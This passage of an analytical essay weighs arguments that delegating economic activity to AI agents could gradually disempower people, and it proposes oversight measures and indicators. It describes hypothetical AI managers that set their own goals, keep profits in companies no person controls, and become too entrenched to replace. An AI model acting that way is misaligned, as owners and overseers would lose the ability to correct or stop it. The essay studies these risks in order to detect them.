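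Inferring the absolute outcome from the relative one requires a further premise about what AI systems want. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models people and AI as bargaining partners and concludes that cooperation breaks down once the AI neither needs people nor cares about them. Economic growth does not prevent this, because a larger economy gives such an AI no reason to share. The result applies to AI systems that bargain for themselves. However many orders it places, a purchasing agent that spends its owner's money within a mandate does not yet do this.

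Relative disempowerment might not matter much if people still got what they wanted. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. An airline passenger, for example, reaches her destination without flying the plane. But she relies on regulators who can ground it, so someone has to keep that power.

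### Why Millidge doubts that capital will protect people

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge rejects the common argument that people will avoid disempowerment because they will own the AI economy and live on its profits. He compares owners of AI companies to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet they lost their dominance within a century or two, in many countries without violence.

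Millidge gives several reasons why this happened and could happen again. Factories were a new kind of capital that earned far more than farmland, and most of the gains went to new firms. An aristocrat could not easily buy a share of all of them, just as an index fund today cannot hold every start-up. *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes a similar problem with AI companies, whose returns have gone increasingly to private investors. Its example is that the sultan of Oman could invest in Elon Musk's company xAI when an ordinary American's retirement account could not do so directly.

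Owners also fail to capture all the value their capital creates. A landlord who knew farming but not manufacturing might charge a mill owner £30 for a site when the mill owner could have paid £100, leaving the mill owner with the other £70. Millidge expects independent AI agents to build up capital from such gaps. He argues that if even 1% of the value went to others in each round of investment, the original owners' share would eventually shrink to almost nothing.

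How long this takes depends on growth as well as the leak. Suppose total wealth grows at a yearly rate *g*, and a fraction *k* of people's gains goes to AI systems, which keep it. People's wealth then grows at *g*(1 − *k*), so each year their share of the total is multiplied by

1 − *kg*/(1 + *g*).

| Yearly growth | Share of gains that leaks | Time until people's share halves |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | About 1,460 years |
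| 5% | 50% | 29 years |
| 100% | 1% | 138 years |
| 100% | 50% | 2.4 years |

In the last row, people still get 50% richer every year, so their disempowerment is only relative. Millidge thinks incumbents probably capture less than half of new value today, which makes a 50% leak seem realistic. But today's leak goes to other people, such as founders and managers, just as the aristocrats lost ground to industrialists. Humanity's share would fall only if AI systems could keep wealth for themselves, which they cannot legally do now. They might still do it in practice through a company that nobody supervises.

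Readers on the LessWrong forum raised other objections to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. One noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. This counts against absolute disempowerment but not against Millidge's main claim, because the heirs no longer run their countries. Another argued that the problem would disappear if AI systems faithfully served their owners. If people owned 90% of the capital, the reader argued, 90% of the AI managers and workers would be devoted to enriching them, an advantage no aristocrat had. That is a strong reply to the claim about leaks, though an owner with a faithful agent could still have little idea of what she owns. A third reader did not think a peaceful decline in human power would be bad, since AI systems might also deserve a share of the future.

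Millidge still expects most people to live better than they do now, and political power to outlast economic power. He also sees little direct incentive to build AI agents that pursue long-term goals of their own, since agents that follow instructions are more useful. The danger he identifies comes specifically from AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs without people, rather than from AI spending in general.

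### Can owners understand and dismiss their AI managers?

Owners do not have to understand an asset to benefit from it. Most people with a pension could not explain how the companies in it make money, but they still get paid. Owners do need a measure of performance that the manager does not control, such as a market price, an audit or a rival's offer.

An owner can keep the right to dismiss a manager but become less able to use it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that dependence on AI can reinforce itself, as systems become so entangled with essential work that removing them is impractical.

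The more it costs to replace an AI manager, the more loss its owner will tolerate before switching. If replacing it costs *S*, and she could otherwise earn a yearly return *r* on that money, switching pays only if the manager's poor choices cost her more than *rS* a year. At a return of 10% and a switching cost of $2 million, she would tolerate losses of up to $200,000 a year. If the staff who knew the business leave and the switching cost rises to $20 million, she would tolerate up to $2 million a year. Her legal position has not changed, but the manager, or the company that supplies it, could now act against her interests and cost her ten times as much before replacing it would pay.

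Switching costs do not always rise. Competition among suppliers and common standards for agents would lower them. An owner could also test whether she can still switch by occasionally running part of the business with a different system.

### Would governments keep protecting owners?

Shares have value because courts and police enforce shareholders' rights. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff the state and defend it. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and used AI systems to do its work would need citizens much less.

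*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI tokens, compares this to states that depend on oil revenue. It says that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, but this is not true of Saudi Arabia, one of its examples. Saudi Arabia spends heavily on its citizens but gives them little say in government, so their disempowerment looks more relative than absolute. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. The comparison suggests that institutions matter most if they are in place before the money arrives, which is also the paper's argument for introducing the tax soon. Shareholders' position would not be secure either, because a government that depended on AI companies would have a reason to protect whoever kept them running, and that might not be their owners.

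Arbel and colleagues are more optimistic about politics. Responding to the worry that the AI-run companies they propose would hasten disempowerment, they argue that without such companies the gains from automation may well go to a few AI developers. People would still vote, and could tax AI-run companies and redistribute the money, ban AI from critical sectors, or let a company grow only as it built up a record of trustworthy behaviour. Taxing these companies might do less harm than taxing people, who may work less when they keep less of their pay.

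Arbel and colleagues' reply assumes that political power survives the loss of economic power, which Kulveit and colleagues deny. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a future in which people keep voting but AI systems they cannot follow make the real decisions. In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to govern decays beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards. Those figures depend on the mechanisms Sahoo assumed and are not a forecast. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* adds that laws protect people only if someone enforces them. If AI systems enforced the laws, this protection would depend on whether those systems cared about people or had built-in constraints. For now, judges, police officers and bank staff do most of the enforcement, so the reply is stronger today than it might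 be later.

Jedlička (2026) criticises the disempowerment thesis on sociological grounds in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse and treat people as onlookers. He thinks organised groups would resist, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they struck in 2023 for limits on AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a "global and permanent" loss of power less likely.

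Jedlička is right that the argument leaves out resistance, and some has already appeared. Several US banks are blocking outside AI agents, and states have banned some uses of pricing algorithms. But resistance can fail, as the machine-breakers' did. A country that restricts AI may also fall behind one that does not, in which case competition would push countries to adopt AI, as it pushes firms in the original argument. Jedlička shows that disempowerment is not inevitable, but does not show that it is unlikely.

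### The case for ordinary delegation

Delegation can give people more influence over their own lives. A shopkeeper who spends 20 hours a week on orders might request quotes from three suppliers. An agent can request quotes from forty, free up those hours, and give her some of the bargaining skill that only large firms could afford before. Less human judgment then goes into each purchase, but she spends more of her week on things she chose.

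Index funds and automated advertising are two large precedents that support this reading. Investors can still sell their shares for what they are worth, and advertisers can still pause a campaign. Owners kept their legal claims in both cases as the amounts grew. Some influence moved to fund managers and advertising platforms, but people own those companies. The more immediate risk in these markets may therefore be that a few people gain power over many others.

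Final demand also remains human, meaning that production ultimately serves what people consume. This can be true even if agents trade mostly with each other. Suppose households buy $100 of goods, and every business spends a fraction *a* of its sales on supplies from other businesses. Total sales are then

$100 / (1 − *a*).

If *a* is 0.5, total sales are $200, of which businesses pay each other $100. If agents make it cheap to divide work among specialists and *a* rises to 0.8, total sales are $500, of which businesses pay each other $400. Trade between agents has quadrupled, but household purchases are still $100.

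The weak point is investment, which also counts as final demand. AI-run companies could spend their profits on data centres that mainly serve other AI-run companies. The companies' owners may want this because they expect larger profits later. Whether such spending serves people depends on whether the owners could stop it and take the money out.

The law still lets an owner revoke an AI agent's mandate and a bank close the agent's access to an account. Arbel and colleagues note that the owner of an AI-run company could take all its assets as dividends and wind it up. They also suggest that the owner might prefer to let successful AI managers use some of the company's assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. That would be a small but important change, since the owner would no longer receive all the proceeds.

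### Separate markets for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto ask how closely AI agents' markets should connect to the human economy. They call a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with each other a "sandbox economy". Such an economy can emerge by accident or by design, and it can vary in permeability, the degree to which events inside it affect the outside economy.

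Tomašev and colleagues expect that unless someone intervenes, a large agent economy will emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy. At the extreme, there are no barriers and AI agents take part in the existing economy, as they already do when they pay by card. A crash among agents could then spread quickly to the rest of the economy. No single firm can prevent this, because a firm that isolated its own agents would lose trade while its rivals stayed connected.

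They propose several ways to design these markets deliberately:

- Agents could use their own currency, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money. If users could convert at most 1% of their credits a day, a panic among agents would reach the outside economy slowly enough for people to react.
- Each user could receive the same number of credits for shared resources such as computing time. If two agents want the same hotel room, one could give way in return for credits that its user can spend on something she values more.
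- Agents could carry signed credentials that record their behaviour. Regulators could revoke these and make it illegal to trade with unregistered agents.
- Automated monitors could flag suspicious trades, and a second automated system could freeze the accounts involved. Human experts would decide only the hardest cases.

Equal credits would stop rich users from outbidding poor ones just by spending more, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent could still bid more skilfully. People without agents would need another way to be heard.

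Credentials and account freezes would mainly make it easier to stop an agent, and equal credits would tie its spending more closely to what people want. None of the proposals would restore human approval of individual trades, which Tomašev and colleagues think is often impossible at the speed agents trade, and the oversight system would leave most monitoring to AI. A separate currency would help with measurement, because every conversion into ordinary money would show how much value people were taking out.

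Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing such markets on small tasks first, such as running a university campus's energy grid. A trial could show whether people can still halt the market after their own staff have stopped doing the work.

### What each reading predicts

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a possible "Hollow Economy", with explosive measured activity and very little human control, and contrasts it with an "Augmented Economy", in which AI extends people's own abilities. Total output would grow strongly in both, so growth alone can't show whether people are losing control, but more specific observations could.

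| Observation | If people keep control | If people are losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of AI proposals | Reviewers approve nearly everything but still catch planted errors | Reviewers approve nearly everything and catch fewer planted errors each year |
| Reversals | Rare, but attempts usually succeed at a steady cost | Rare, and attempts fail more often or cost more |
| Owner withdrawals | Owners get money when they ask, even against the AI manager's advice | Owners stop asking, or meet delays and refusals |
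| Retained profits | Owners know what the money is for and can change the plan | Profits build up in companies with no active human owner |
| Spending between agents | Most of it can be traced to things people consume | A growing part supports only the expansion of AI-run companies |

Approval rates and reversal counts alone would be misleading. Approval rates should approach 100% under both readings, so only the planted errors can distinguish between them. A low number of reversals could mean that few were needed or that nobody could make one, so the useful figure is the share of attempted reversals that succeed. Firms could run practice reversals to get enough cases.

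High retained profits are also an ambiguous sign of disempowerment. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, paid no dividend for decades, and its shareholders, who could sell their shares or vote for new directors, were mostly happy. Statisticians would therefore need to know whether a company's owners have recently changed an instruction, replaced an agent or withdrawn money. Owners who have done none of these for five years may be content or may have lost the ability, and a test withdrawal would help to show which.

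### Two economies with the same AI spending

In each of two hypothetical countries, Alder and Birch, AI agents send $100 billion of payments a year, and the companies that use them hold $50 billion of assets and earn $10 billion of profit.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the objective | Households and company owners, who revise it regularly | AI managers, which have set new goals since the founders left |
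| Selects each transaction | People, from options that agents find | AI agents |
| Approves it | The person or firm that pays | Nobody |
| Can stop or reverse it | Buyers can cancel orders, and owners can replace the agents | No person, because the companies own each other |
| Receives the proceeds | Human owners, who withdraw $8 billion of the profit | The companies, which pay people $0.2 billion |

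Payment statistics would show $100 billion for both Alder and Birch. But $80 billion of Alder's total buys things for households, compared with $10 billion of Birch's. The rest of Birch's total passes between companies' agents.

The difference would grow. Alder's companies keep $2 billion of profit a year, which adds 4% to their assets. Birch's keep $9.8 billion, which adds almost 20%. If their returns and the share of profit they keep stayed constant, Birch's companies would double their assets in under four years, and Alder's in about 18. The assets of companies without human owners would therefore give an earlier warning than the volume of AI payments.

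No existing economy is close to Birch, and people in Alder are more cautious than most real users of automation. If they let agents select and approve every purchase, they would be in roughly the same position as today's advertisers and index fund investors. They could still change the objective, replace the agents and take the profits. Alder would become like Birch only if its people lost those powers too, which could happen without any increase in the $100 billion.
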